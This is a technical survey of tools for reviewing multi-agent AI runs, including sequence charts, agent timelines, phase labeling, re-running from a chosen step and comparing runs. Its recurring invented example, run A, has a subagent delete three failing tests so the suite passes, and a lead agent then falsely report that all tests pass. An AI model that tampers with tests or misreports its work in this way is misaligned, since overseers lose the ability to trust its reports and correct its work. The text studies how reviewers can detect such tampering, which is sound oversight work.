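When a subagent receives one request and returns one report, the span tree already implies most of the message order. The tree is not enough when agents exchange messages while they work, because a parent link records who started an agent, not the messages it received afterwards.

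### ShiViz and its user studies

*Visualizing Distributed System Executions* (Beschastnikh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents ShiViz, a free browser program that draws such charts from the logs of distributed systems. The XVector libraries add the vector clocks to the logs. ShiViz draws a vertical line for each machine or program thread, a circle for each event, and links to show the recorded order. Each log entry appears beside the chart, level with its circle.

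Users can also search for a pattern of messages by drawing it as a small chart, such as one showing a client's request that gets no reply within three events. ShiViz then highlights every match. A reviewer could search the same way for delegations that never got a report.

When Beschastnikh and colleagues added the clocks to a database, it handled 13% fewer requests on average and took 7% longer to respond. They consider this slowdown acceptable in development but not in production. Agents usually wait seconds for each model response, so the delay would matter less in agent runs.

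#### The controlled experiment

In the main study, 39 people at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had an hour to answer 15 questions about logs from three systems. Twenty-four used ShiViz after a ten-minute introduction, and the other 15 read the raw logs, which included the vector clocks. The ShiViz group averaged about 77% correct answers and the raw-log group 53%. The gap was 1.56 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

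| Question | Correct with ShiViz | Correct with raw logs |
|---|---|---|
| Which two machines exchange requests and responses? | 96% | 33% |
| How many such exchanges are there? | 75% | 20% |
| Which thread behaves most like a given thread? (two questions) | 58%, 63% | 7%, 7% |
| How do two runs compare in their number of exchanges? | 100% | 47% |
| Which machine started the broadcast? | 96% | 100% |
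| Which machines logged a certain event? | 63% | 87% |
| What role does a certain machine play? | 54% | 60% |
| Why do the charts of two runs look different? | 13% | 7% |

Six questions individually showed a statistically significant difference, all in favor of ShiViz. They include the first five questions in the table, counting the row with two questions as two. Three of the six were about request-response exchanges, which ShiViz has a built-in search for. A text search worked at least as well as ShiViz for finding a named event.

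The last row is the most relevant to agent review. The two runs differed because a client had sent one extra request, and hardly anyone in either group could explain this. The chart helped people find and count exchanges, but not explain how the runs differed. At the time, ShiViz could show two runs side by side but could not highlight their differences. Beschastnikh and colleagues added highlighting partly because of this result.

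The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Beschastnikh and colleagues report random assignment, but all 24 ShiViz users were students in one course, while the other group included a professor.

#### Use in a course and in research

Seventy students at the University of British Columbia used ShiViz for two homework assignments that required them to write about it. One group noticed that two machines often acted as coordinator at the same time, which their program was supposed to prevent. Others found the charts complicated when many machines were active at once. The students' praise is weak evidence because they had to write about the tool and there was no comparison group.

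Two experienced researchers also used ShiViz in their own work. One compared runs of 600 to 700 messages among five machines to find where the runs diverged. The other had spent weeks on a performance problem with tools that computed averages. Her log had about 70 million events, far too many for ShiViz, so she loaded about 4,000 of them. Within hours she found that some threads were waking up too late to take their turn. Like her, a reviewer with a long agent run would have to pick the right events to load.

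### Lanes in agent viewers

Honeycomb's Agent Timeline opens with a list of conversations from the last 60 days, with the number of agents, tool calls, tokens and failures in each. A conversation is all the traces that share a conversation ID. When the user picks one, its spans appear on a time axis, grouped by agent name and then into agent invocations, model calls and tool calls. The user can collapse the groups and select part of the time axis with a slider. A panel below the timeline lists the underlying traces, from which the user can open the full waterfall.

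Honeycomb's *Agent Timeline Is Now Generally Available* illustrates the order of investigation with a customer who asks where a refund is. A supervisor agent might pass the question to a refund agent and an order-status agent, which together might make a dozen model calls and 17 tool calls. Someone reviewing the run can start from the conversation, find the misbehaving agent, and then trace its tool call to the failing server. The company says it built the view to cut one such investigation from 40 minutes to five, which is a goal rather than a measured result.

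Starting from the conversation also helps when a parent link is broken. If run A's subagent ends up in a separate trace, both traces still appear together, as long as the conversation ID reached the subagent's process. But grouping by name would presumably put several subagents with the same name in one group, where their steps overlap.

Honeycomb calls the rows swimlanes and says they show handoffs. Its documentation doesn't describe message arrows, so users have to open the spans to read what one agent told another.

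Laminar's trace viewer puts a similar strip of lanes above the text of a run. Its example shows an agent team investigating a server incident for 1 minute 42 seconds, with the lead agent's model calls along the top and three subagents starting at the same point below. Laminar's *Viewing traces* describes showing each subagent in the text as a card instead of a long series of spans. The cards keep the lead agent's conversation readable but, like a collapsed branch in a waterfall, would hide run A's edit.

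Splitting a run by agent also helps with automated review. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* explains that Inspect Scout, an open-source package for checking transcripts, can divide a run into a tree with one branch per agent and have a language model answer a question about each branch. One example has a main agent and four subagents, so the model gives five answers instead of one. In run A, the model could answer separately whether the lead agent and the subagent had tampered with the tests. This method can miss harm that no single conversation contains, such as when one agent saves a dangerous script and another runs it without reading it.

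Some research tools also let developers intervene in the exchange. In AGDebugger, for example, they can edit a message and rerun the agents from that point.

### Crowded charts and missing arrows

ITU-T describes sequence charts mainly as a way to specify selected cases, and they become hard to read when software draws everything in a log. On a 900-pixel-wide chart of Pilditch and colleagues' research-paper run, the lifelines of the lead agent and its 79 subagents would be about 11 pixels apart, which leaves no room for labels, and an arrow from the first line to the last would cross 78 others. Broadcasts make this worse, because the chart needs 90 arrows if each of ten agents sends one message to all the others.

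Rearranging the lines can shorten some arrows. Beschastnikh and colleagues note that finding the arrangement with the fewest crossings is computationally hard. ShiViz simply sorts the lines by number of events or by their order in the log. If a run has one lead agent, placing that agent's line in the middle is an easy improvement. A viewer could also draw a broadcast as one horizontal bar with a mark at each recipient.

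Filtering and folding remove more. ShiViz can hide a line and use a dashed link to connect events that depended on each other through the hidden participant. It can also show only the lines that communicated directly with a chosen one. ITU-T's charts let one line stand for a whole group, with a separate chart showing what happened inside the group, so the 79 subagents could be drawn as a few teams.

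By default, ShiViz also folds any series of events without messages into one circle labeled with the number of events. In a test on seven logs from a social network program, this folded 62% to 87% of the events. Folding suits engineers who are studying communication, but in run A it would reduce the subagent's seven steps between the request and the report to a circle labeled "7", hiding the deletion of the tests. A viewer for agents should probably leave file changes visible when it folds other events.

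Repeated exchanges also clutter a chart. If an agent asks a search agent for the same information twenty times, a viewer can draw the exchange once in a box labeled "20 times", much as UML marks a loop. The viewer should group messages by their text as well as their direction. Otherwise, the box would hide a request for different information.

#### Files and message boards

Agents can also influence each other without sending a message. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. Shared files have the same effect in agent runs. Pilditch and colleagues found 922 cases in which one session opened another's file. None of these would appear as an arrow between agents, and vector clocks that only messages update could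 mark the write and the read as concurrent.

The remedy is to treat the file as a participant with its own line, drawing an arrow in for each write and an arrow out for each read. The researcher with the slow threads did something similar in ShiViz by recording the release of a lock as a sent message and its acquisition as a received one. If run A's project folder had a line, an arrow would reach it from the subagent at second 85, and another would go from it to the test program at second 95. No arrow would go from the folder to the lead agent after the edit, which would show that the lead agent never looked at the changed file, although it could have.

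A message board, like the one OpenAI's agents used during the July 2026 intrusion, can have its own line too. This works only if the log records who read each post, because the posts alone don't show which agents knew what the others had written.

#### What an arrow leaves out

An arrow's label has room for only a few words, so a person or program has to condense a request to a subagent that may run to several pages. "Repair" is a fair label for the request in run A, but it would also fit a request that told the subagent to get the tests to pass by any means. A reviewer has to open the full message to find out whether the lead agent caused the deletion.

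An arrow shows that a message arrived, but not whether the agent still had it in context after a later compaction. Marking each compaction on the agent's line would at least show the reviewer where to check.

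## Grouping low-level steps into phases and re-running from a chosen step

Several research prototypes group steps by purpose, whereas folding a sequence chart hides the steps between two messages regardless of what they did. Each group has a label, called a phase, such as finding a bug, editing or testing, and a reviewer can read a few phases before opening any text. Some of these prototypes also let the reviewer go back to a step, change something and run the agent again from there.

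Event-sequence researchers were grouping events long before AI agents existed. LifeLines could collapse part of a personal history, and Zinat and colleagues found stage progression among the analysis goals in older work. Agent traces add commands whose purpose depends on what came before, and long texts in which the agent describes its own progress.

### Phases assigned by rules

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, introduced Graphectory, a method for turning a coding agent's trace into a graph. It has three phases: localization (finding the bug), patching (changing the code to fix it) and validation (checking the fix). The name of a command often doesn't settle its phase, because an agent may run the same test to reproduce a bug and later to check the repair. The rules therefore also consider which file the agent touched and whether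 it has already patched anything:

1. Split chained commands into separate actions.
2. If an action has only one plausible purpose, use that phase.
3. Label an edit to an ordinary source file as patching.
4. Label an edit to a test file as localization before the first patch and as validation after it.
5. Treat test runs in the same way: localization before the first patch, validation after it.
6. Label reading and searching as localization, except when the agent reads a test file after the first patch, which is validation.
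7. Label everything else as general.

To develop the rules, two of the researchers and a language model separately labeled each type of action, and the researchers then settled the disagreements.

Each distinct action becomes a node, and arrows show the order. If the agent repeats a command with the same arguments, the arrow returns to the existing node, so repetition appears as a loop. Other lines connect folders to the files inside them, which shows when an agent entered the wrong folder and had to back out. In the viewer by Jyu and colleagues, a node has two colors if the command served two phases, and clicking the node opens a tab for each occurrence. A side panel shows which files the agent read or edited, and when.

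Graphectory can also shorten a run to a string of phases. Two agents fixed the same bug in the web framework Django. One agent's run became L₅P₅LPV, which stands for five localization steps (L), five patching steps (P), one more of each, and a test (V). The other's became L₆P, which stands for six localization steps and one patching step, so that agent never tested its fix.

Jyu and colleagues applied the method to 3,973 runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The raw records average 35,664 lines, and the graphs average 34.5 nodes. Merging repeated actions shrinks the graphs by only about 15%, so most of the reduction comes from hiding the text behind the nodes. The number of lines also depends heavily on the file format. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent's records average 144,587 lines and OpenHands's average 2,004, yet the OpenHands graphs have more nodes (60 against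 46).

The table shows how two sets of rules label the tool calls in runs A and B. The simple rules label every edit as patching and every later test run as validation.

| Tool call | Simple rules, both runs | Graphectory, run A | Graphectory, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test run | Localization | Localization | Localization |
| Read source file | Localization | Localization | Localization |
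| Edit | Patching | Localization | Patching |
| Second test run | Validation | Localization | Validation |

Under the simple rules, the agent in run A appears to find the bug, edit the code and validate the result. Graphectory separates the two runs because it checks which file the edit changed. Run A never leaves the localization phase, so a reviewer can see that the agent reported success without patching anything. The label on the edit is still wrong, because deleting tests does not help find a bug.

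If the subagent had first added a comment to the source file, the labels would hide the problem again, because Graphectory would label the comment as patching, and the deletion and the second test run as validation. Merging also causes trouble, because both test runs in run A use the same command and so share a node, although one ran 40 tests and the other 37. A reviewer would have to open both tabs to notice the difference.

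Even when the phases are correct, they are weak evidence of whether the work succeeded. When SWE-agent used the model DeepSeek-R1 on easy tasks, the dominant pattern was localization followed by patching and then validation, for both solved and unsolved tasks. The Django agent that skipped validation had still fixed its bug.

### Generated summaries

Summaries can cover a wider range of work than rules like these, which need a list of known commands. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer for simulations of human societies in which many agents interact. The viewer builds behaviors from raw events, summarizes them in a hierarchy along a time axis, and looks for causal links between behaviors. Those links are inferred, so a reviewer should check them before relying on them.

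*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes its three levels from Activity Theory, a psychological framework for describing human work. An activity has a broad motive, each action within it has a particular goal, and operations are the concrete steps. In run A, the activity is to make the tests pass, the actions are to run the tests and repair the code, and the operations include reading and editing files.

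DiLLS works with teams in which one agent plans and directs the others. It opens with a table of the plans the team tried. Each plan lists its actions, their status (completed, failed or not started) and the agents involved. A row of markers shows which operations made progress. A warning icon between two plans opens the team's explanation of why the first one got stuck. Clicking a group of markers opens a list of operations, and clicking an operation opens the log.

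DiLLS gets the status and progress labels by prompting the agents to assess their own work, so a misled agent produces a misleading label. The lead agent in run A has received only the message "all tests pass", so it would probably mark the repair as completed. The list of operations might still mention the deletion, but a reviewer who trusts the table has no reason to open the list.

A wrong label can also help a reviewer find a problem. One person testing DiLLS saw that the agents had recorded progress after finding an article's web address, although an earlier plan had got just as far. She looked at the details and concluded that the agents weren't considering the earlier plan's results when they judged their progress.

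*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for coding agents that has a model summarize each message in one sentence. The model also sees the preceding event, so that it can describe only what is new. After each tool call, the debugger saves the state of the project's files and has a model describe the difference, based on the changed lines rather than on what the agent said about them. For run A, this description could read "Remove three failing tests" or "Update test file". Both are true, but only the first would alert a reviewer. In either case, the reviewer can open the exact change with one click.

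### Labels chosen by people

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the labeling to people. It divides each step of a bug-fixing agent into a thought, an action and a result. The reviewer assigns the action to one of eight categories, such as "locate", "generate fix" or "run tests", and then chooses from twelve labels for the relations between parts. For example, when a test fails, the relation between that result and the agent's next thought is "informative" if the thought uses the failure to plan a fix, and "misinterpretation" if it draws the wrong conclusion. A compact graph shows one node per step, and a detailed one shows all three parts. Reviewers can filter for repetition, changes of direction or ignored feedback.

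Labeling agent runs takes a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Bouzenia and Pradel labeled about 14,000 pairs of parts in 120 runs. The first round took months.

A fixed vocabulary may also have no good label for a fault. None of the eight categories describes deleting a test, so a reviewer of run A would have to choose something like "generate fix" or "refactor". TraceView's relations connect parts of the same step or of neighboring steps. If the subagent thought "remove the failing tests" and then did so, the thought and the action align with each other but conflict with the user's request, and no relation connects a step to that request. The relations also don't connect one test result to another, so they don't highlight the drop from 40 tests to 37.

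Annotrace has no fixed vocabulary; reviewers write their own questions. They can limit a question to certain kinds of steps or make it appear only after a particular answer. For example, "What went wrong?" might appear only if the reviewer has marked an error as critical. A reviewer worried about tampering could ask whether each edit removes or weakens a test, which is much more likely to expose run A than asking whether the step was correct.

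In Annotrace, a model can suggest up to three questions after reading ten randomly chosen runs. This sample may miss rare faults. If 5% of runs contain tampering, a sample of ten has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of them. When the model also answers the questions, Annotrace records which answers came from the model and never replaces a person's answers with them.

When two reviewers label the same steps, Huang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa as well as the percentage of matching answers. Kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

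*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. Suppose one reviewer marks all 12 steps of run A as correct and another marks only the deletion as wrong. They agree on 11 of 12 steps, or 92%, even though the first reviewer missed the only fault. The expected agreement is also 11/12, so kappa is 0.

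### Editing, stepping and forking

Older event-sequence tools were only for reading records, such as patient histories, which can't be run again with a different drug. Designers of agent tools took the idea of re-running from software debugging, where programmers routinely pause a program, change a value and continue. A person re-running an agent often changes a sentence.

#### AGDebugger

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that communicate by messages. It lists all past messages and the queue of waiting messages. The user can pause the team, let it process one message at a time, or send a new message to one agent or to all of them. The user can also restart the team from an earlier message, with or without editing it.

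One test task is to find a baseball statistic about the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977. The lead agent told a web-browsing agent to find the player and report the number, and the team got it wrong. A user can go back and edit that message to tell the browsing agent to sort the table by walks, then read the top row.

To let users re-run from a chosen step, AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every new message. A reset loads the saved states and starts a new session, and the old session remains available. The saved state is approximate. For the browsing agent, it includes the web address and the position on the page, but not what the remote server was doing. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough because the agent looks at its surroundings again before it continues.

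An overview shows each session as a column of rectangles, one per message. A dash marks the reset, and messages from before it are faded. The two versions line up at the reset, much as LifeLines2 lines up patient records at a sentinel event. However, the rectangles show only the order of messages, not their timing. The design comes from diagrams of software version histories. Comparing separate runs requires other tools, such as InconLens and SeaView.

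#### AgentStepper

AgentStepper adapts the breakpoint, a place where a debugger pauses a program. By default, it can pause before and after every model call and tool call. At each pause, the developer can change the prompt, the model's response, the tool call or the tool's output. If a developer had paused run A at second 85, they could have read the request to delete the tests and replaced it before the tool ran.

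AgentStepper shows messages between the agent program and the model in one column, and messages between the program and its tools in another. It can also open finished runs, but stepping and editing require a live agent. Hutter and Pradel connected it to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

#### VibeTrace

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow of icons for 12 types of action. An icon's size shows how long the action took, its opacity shows how many tokens it used, and failures are red. As in a waterfall view, run A's deletion would be tiny, and the first test run would probably be large and red.

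The user can fork the run at any earlier step by giving a new instruction there. The agent keeps everything from before the fork, and the abandoned branch stays visible in gray. One user had asked for an app that suggests meals but disliked the visual style the agent chose. He forked the run just before the agent started building, keeping the earlier discussion of the app's features, and told the agent to settle the design with him first.

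VibeTrace can then turn the correction into a skill, a written instruction for future tasks. In this case, the skill told the agent to agree on a visual style before starting similar projects. If the second branch went better only by luck, though, the agent may follow a useless instruction from then on.

#### AgentGUI

AgentGUI is designed for steering a long run while it is in progress. It shows each agent at a desk in a drawing of an office, with a feed of its activity, a timeline in clock time, a technical log and a view of its commands. During the run, the user can interrupt an agent with a message, rewrite its task or switch it to a different model.

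An automated manager can also check the work by breaking the task into criteria and looking for evidence in the transcript and the files. It then marks the task as solved or sends the agent back with comments. Zhao and colleagues tested this on small models that had to produce 15 files from an invented patient chart. In 50 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, one check raised completion from 44% to 78%. The score counted only whether the files existed, and some of the gain may have come simply from giving the agent another turn. In run A, a manager whose only criterion was "all tests pass" would mark the task as solved.

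### What a re-run can prove about a cause

A replay shows the same recorded steps every time. In a re-run, the model generates new responses, which can differ even if the reviewer changes nothing, because models usually generate text partly at random.

Liu and colleagues took 153 tasks on which SWE-agent had gone in circles, stalled or skipped a phase, and reran each one three times. The problem came back in at least two of the three reruns for only 86 tasks. For the other 67, a reviewer who changed the prompt and reran the task might well have credited the change with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

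A re-run can also be misleading if the files don't come from the same moment as the conversation. Suppose a reviewer resets run A's conversation to second 66 but leaves the project folder as it was at the end. The three failing tests are already gone, so the tests will pass even if the subagent now does nothing. If the reviewer has also told the subagent not to touch the tests, the instruction will seem to have worked. AgentStepper's saved versions could restore the project's files to the right moment, but not software the agent installed elsewhere on the machine. AgentGUI saves a copy of an agent's workspace along with its trace.

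A reset can't undo everything an agent does. Epperson and colleagues give the example of sending an email. A re-run might send the email again. An investigator could give the agent the recorded outputs instead of running the tools again, but this works only while the agent makes the same calls as before.

For these reasons, a useful test needs several re-runs with the change and several without it. Suppose a reviewer restores run A completely to second 50, when the lead agent asks for the repair. The subagent deletes tests in six of ten re-runs with the original request, but in only one of ten when the sentence "Do not change the tests" is added. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A single re-run with the added sentence and no deletion would be weak evidence, because four of the ten re-runs with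 the original request had no deletion either.

Such a comparison should also use the same standard of success for both sides. Liu and colleagues tried an automatic monitor on the 86 tasks with recurring problems. When the agent skipped a phase or went in circles, the monitor discarded its latest step and sent it a short warning. The reported percentages correspond to 9 solved tasks without the monitor and 19 with it. But without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all the repeated attempts that showed the problem, while the monitored agent apparently had one attempt per task. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed twice in a row only 16% of the time, so some of the improvement may come from the scoring.

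Even a fair comparison shows only that a change affects how often something happens. A change can fix a problem without reversing its cause. For example, adding the sentence "Do not change the tests" might prevent most test deletions even if the original request was reasonable and the model simply tends to cheat.

If editing a message and re-running doesn't fix the failure, the suspected cause may still be correct. The browsing agent in AGDebugger could handle only one task per instruction, so sensible edits that asked for several steps didn't work. Late edits can also have little effect because the model still sees all the earlier messages. In Epperson and colleagues' study, both people who steered the agents to the right answer had edited messages near the beginning.

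The step a reviewer restarts from determines what the re-run tests. Restarting run A at second 50 tests the lead agent's request, and restarting at second 66 tests what the subagent does after reading the source file. A reviewer who wants to know whether the lead agent would have covered up the deletion can restart at second 150 and change the subagent's report to "I deleted the three failing tests, and the other 37 pass". If the lead agent then tells the user about the deletion in nearly every re-run, its false report of success in run A probably came from missing information. If it still reports success without mentioning the deletion, a more honest subagent would not have been enough to prevent the false report.

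## Comparing two runs or two groups of runs

Re-running an agent or testing a new prompt or model gives a reviewer several records of the same task. Aligning the records at a shared event, such as the first failing test, lets the reviewer compare their timing around it. To find other differences, the reviewer has to match the records step by step or, with large groups, count how often each behavior occurs.

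### Three layouts

Gleicher, Albers and colleagues surveyed designs for comparing data and found that all of them are built from three basic layouts (*Visual comparison for information visualization*, 2011).

| Layout | What the reader sees | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juxtaposition | Two charts side by side | The charts are small, or the reader wants to see each one whole | Matching parts are far apart, so the reader has to remember one while looking for the other |
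| Superposition | Both records in one chart | They share their axes and differ in few places | Many marks cover each other |
| Explicit encoding | Only the computed differences | The designer knows which differences matter | The records differ in something the program doesn't compare |

Advice like this is based partly on designers' experience. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* reviews 127 papers that use these layouts, and only 15 of them include quantitative user studies.

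Runs A and B differ only in the subagent's edit, so their waterfall views look the same side by side, and the bars line up exactly if a viewer overlays them. A view showing only differences in start times and durations would be blank, but a diff of the project's files would show the edit.

### Edit distance and alignment

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two event sequences is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one into the other, where each change deletes an event, inserts an event or changes an event's type.

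Run C, the invented run in which a single agent reads two files before testing, makes a good example because it differs from run A in several places. With `T` for a test run, `R` for a file read and `E` for an edit, run A's tool calls are TRET (leaving out the call that starts the subagent) and run C's are RRTET. A program finds the distance by solving shorter versions of the problem first:

1. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* calls of run A and the first *j* calls of run C.
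2. If one of the two is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*.
3. Every other value is the smallest of *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1 and *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*. The first two options delete or insert a call. The third pairs the two latest calls, and *c* is 0 if they have the same type and 1 if they don't.
4. The value in the bottom right corner is the distance between the complete sequences.

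| | Start | R | R | T | E | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **R** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **E** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **T** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The distance is 2. Tracing the choices back from the corner also shows which calls the program paired, and a viewer can use these pairs to line up the two runs. This is a global alignment, which matches the sequences from end to end and inserts a gap where an event in one has no counterpart in the other. The standard method, Needleman–Wunsch, fills in a similar table but maximizes a score that rises with each match and falls with each mismatch or gap.

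A basic alignment starts both sequences at the left. A local alignment, in the simple form used here, shifts one whole sequence, without inserting gaps, to line up the longest unbroken stretch that the two share.

```
Basic     Run A   T R E T
          Run C   R R T E T      1 match

Local     Run A     T R E T
          Run C   R R T E T      2 matches

Global    Run A   T R - E T
          Run C   R R T E T      3 matches
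```

The global alignment has the most matches, but it puts run A's first test run opposite a file read and run C's first test run opposite a gap. A reviewer who wants to know how each agent reacted to the failing tests would do better to align the runs at that failure. A heavy penalty for mismatches would stop the program from pairing a test with a read. But if the penalty for gaps is low, alignments that match the file reads tie with one that matches the first test runs, and the program has to pick arbitrarily.

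Gaps can also mislead. Montana, Resinas and Villa-Uriol point out in *Addressing Directly-Follows Graphs limitations with visualization of event sequences* that gaps don't represent real time and can make the wider context harder to see. In the example, the gap in run A could look like a pause, although the subagent went straight on to the edit.

### How well people judge aligned sequences

*The Effect of Alignment on People's Ability to Judge Event Sequence Similarity* (Ruddle, Bernard and colleagues, 2021) tested all three alignments on 42 students and staff. Each participant used only one kind of alignment and made 180 judgments. For each judgment, they saw a target sequence of six colored events and chose which of two other sequences was more similar to it. The correct choice had an edit distance of 1 or 2 from the target, and the wrong one had twice that distance.

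Ruddle and colleagues measured trained performance in the last two of five blocks, when people had stopped getting faster:

| Alignment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Global | 98% |
| Basic | 95% |
| Local | 93% |

Only the difference between global and local alignment was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that global alignment is better than starting both sequences at the left. Most answers took roughly 3 to 8 seconds. Alignment type had no significant overall effect on time, although the global group was the slowest for every combination of edits.

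People seem to have counted the events that lined up, which isn't always a good guide to edit distance. In 62% of the local group's errors, the wrong choice had at least as many events lined up with the target as the correct one. In 47% of the basic group's errors, the two choices had the same number of events lined up with the target. The global group stayed accurate when the differences were small, but mismatched events slowed it down. Ruddle and colleagues therefore recommend heavier penalties for mismatches.

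They expect global alignment to help more with longer sequences but didn't test any. Six colored events are also much easier to take in than an agent run with hundreds of steps, and judging overall similarity is a different task from finding the one step that matters.

### How the coding of events changes the result

Before a program can compare runs, someone has to decide which events count as the same type. The distance between two runs depends on this decision.

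| What the event type includes | Distance between runs A and B |
|---|---|
| The tool, so both edits are "edit file" | 0 |
| The tool and the kind of file, so "edit test file" differs from "edit source file" | 1 |
| The tool, the kind of file and the number of tests | 2 |

The first coding makes the two sequences identical, so no alignment or layout can reveal the deletion. Adding detail helps only up to a point. If the event type included the full text of every edit, two correct repairs with different variable names would count as different events, and hardly any two runs would match.

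The distance also doesn't measure how serious a difference is. With the second coding, a copy of run B with one unnecessary file read added is just as far from run B as run A is. A designer can give some changes more weight, but has to know in advance which ones matter. Comparing a run with a permitted process instead of another run requires the same decisions about event types.

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, avoid much of this problem by building their own websites. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks across ten sites. Each site records what the agent's clicks and typing achieve, such as running a search or opening an item's page. It also records the agent's state, meaning its place on the site and the information it has seen about each item.

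The comparison takes a successful and a failed run of the same task and finds the last state they share. Chung and colleagues call this the bifurcation point and sort failures by what happened next:

- In a wrong branch, the two agents take different actions, neither of which completes the task.
- In a delayed commit, the successful agent takes the final action, such as sending a message, and the other carries on.
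- In a premature commit, the failing agent takes the final action while the successful one keeps looking.

For most of the six agents tested, the most common wrong branch was opening the wrong item's page. This method locates more precisely than an edit distance could where the runs diverge, but the cause may lie earlier, because the recorded state leaves out the model's reasoning. Two agents can share a state after one has already misread the task. The method also depends on a record of state that ordinary websites and software projects don't keep.

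### Testing for differences between two groups

Matching pairs of runs is no longer practical when each group has hundreds of runs. *CoCo*, from HCIL, the University of Maryland laboratory that developed LifeLines, uses statistical tests to compare two groups of event sequences, or cohorts. It can test, for example, whether an event type occurs in more sequences of one cohort, whether one event follows another more often, or whether more time passes between them. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Comparing Cohorts of Event Sequences*, the dissertation on CoCo, calls this "high-volume hypothesis testing".

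Running many tests at once can produce many false positives. Suppose a reviewer compares successful and failed agent runs that contain 20 types of event, testing whether each type occurs (20 tests) and whether one type directly follows another (20 × 20 = 400 tests). If the groups don't differ and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the reviewer should expect 420 × 0.05 = 21 false positives. Even the first 20 tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one, if they are independent.

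The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00012. This makes both false and true discoveries rare. Another approach is to search half of the runs for differences and then test only the most interesting differences on the other half. Testing ten differences at the 5% threshold would produce at most 0.5 false discoveries on average.

Even a real difference may have an uninteresting explanation. Failed runs may contain more file reads because their tasks were harder, in which case fewer reads wouldn't have helped. Comparing runs of the same tasks rules out this explanation.

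Statistical tests are also a poor way to look for rare, serious faults. If agents edit a test file in 3 of 100 runs with the old prompt and 9 of 100 with the new one, the difference isn't significant at the 5% level, even without a correction. But a reviewer looking for tampering should open all 12 runs.

### MatrixWave

CoCo's tests cover one feature at a time, so a reviewer may also want to see how whole sequences changed. *MatrixWave* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) compares the paths visitors took through a website on two different days. Analysts often draw such paths as a Sankey diagram, in which wider bands represent more visitors. On a large website, so many bands cross that they become impossible to follow.

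MatrixWave replaces the bands between two steps with a transition matrix, a grid whose rows are the pages at one step and whose columns are the pages at the next. A black square in each cell shows how many visitors made that move, averaged over the two days. The cell's background color shows which day had more and by how much. MatrixWave rotates the grids 45 degrees and joins them in a zigzag, so the columns of one grid become the rows of the next and a reader can follow a path through them.

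This design combines superposition with explicit encoding. Zhao and colleagues decided against two separate charts because matching parts would have been too far apart.

A user study compared MatrixWave with a Sankey diagram that used the same colors to show differences. Twelve people from a large IT company answered eight questions with each. The data came from a real website and had 167 nodes (each a page at a particular step) and 902 links between them.

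| | MatrixWave | Sankey diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 79% |
| Average time for correct answers | 34.0 seconds | 38.2 seconds |

The accuracy gap between MatrixWave and the Sankey diagram was largest, at about 30 percentage points, for questions about individual links. Participants did equally well with both on questions about single pages. They were significantly faster with MatrixWave only when comparing traffic between different steps. Eight participants preferred MatrixWave and two preferred the Sankey diagram. Three found MatrixWave's zigzag confusing at first, and some disliked tilting their heads to read the labels.

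Zhao and colleagues had already highlighted the relevant pages and links, so the study tested how well participants could read the visualization more than how well they could search it. They suggest that a Sankey diagram may work better for small data with few links, because people already know how to read one.

For agents, the rows and columns would be types of tool call, and the two groups could be runs before and after a prompt change. In run A, the second call reads a file and the third edits a test file. If more agents did this after the change, the cell for that pair of calls would change color. However, one extra file read at the start would move the same behavior into the next grid, so agents that tamper with tests at different steps would be spread over many cells. The color also shows the percentage difference by default, so an increase from one run to three would appear as 200%,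 and only the tiny black square would show how few runs were involved.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, deal with this variation by comparing runs at milestones instead of at numbered steps. Their tool is for developers whose agents succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. It works with systems in which a lead agent directs the others. A milestone, which they call an information node, is a point where the agents have learned enough to move on, such as when they know a database's structure. It doesn't matter how they learned it. The tool proposes milestones in four steps:

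1. It collects the lead agent's messages from each run and ignores most of what the other agents wrote.
2. It turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Where two neighboring messages differ by more than a set amount, it starts a new segment.
3. A language model summarizes each segment, and the tool merges similar summaries.
4. The developer renames, merges, splits or deletes the proposals and confirms the final set.

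A model then judges which runs reached each milestone. A Sankey diagram shows the runs moving between milestones, with green for success, red for failure and orange for runs that failed but recovered. Clicking a band opens the action sequences of its runs, one row per run, and from there the developer can open the logs.

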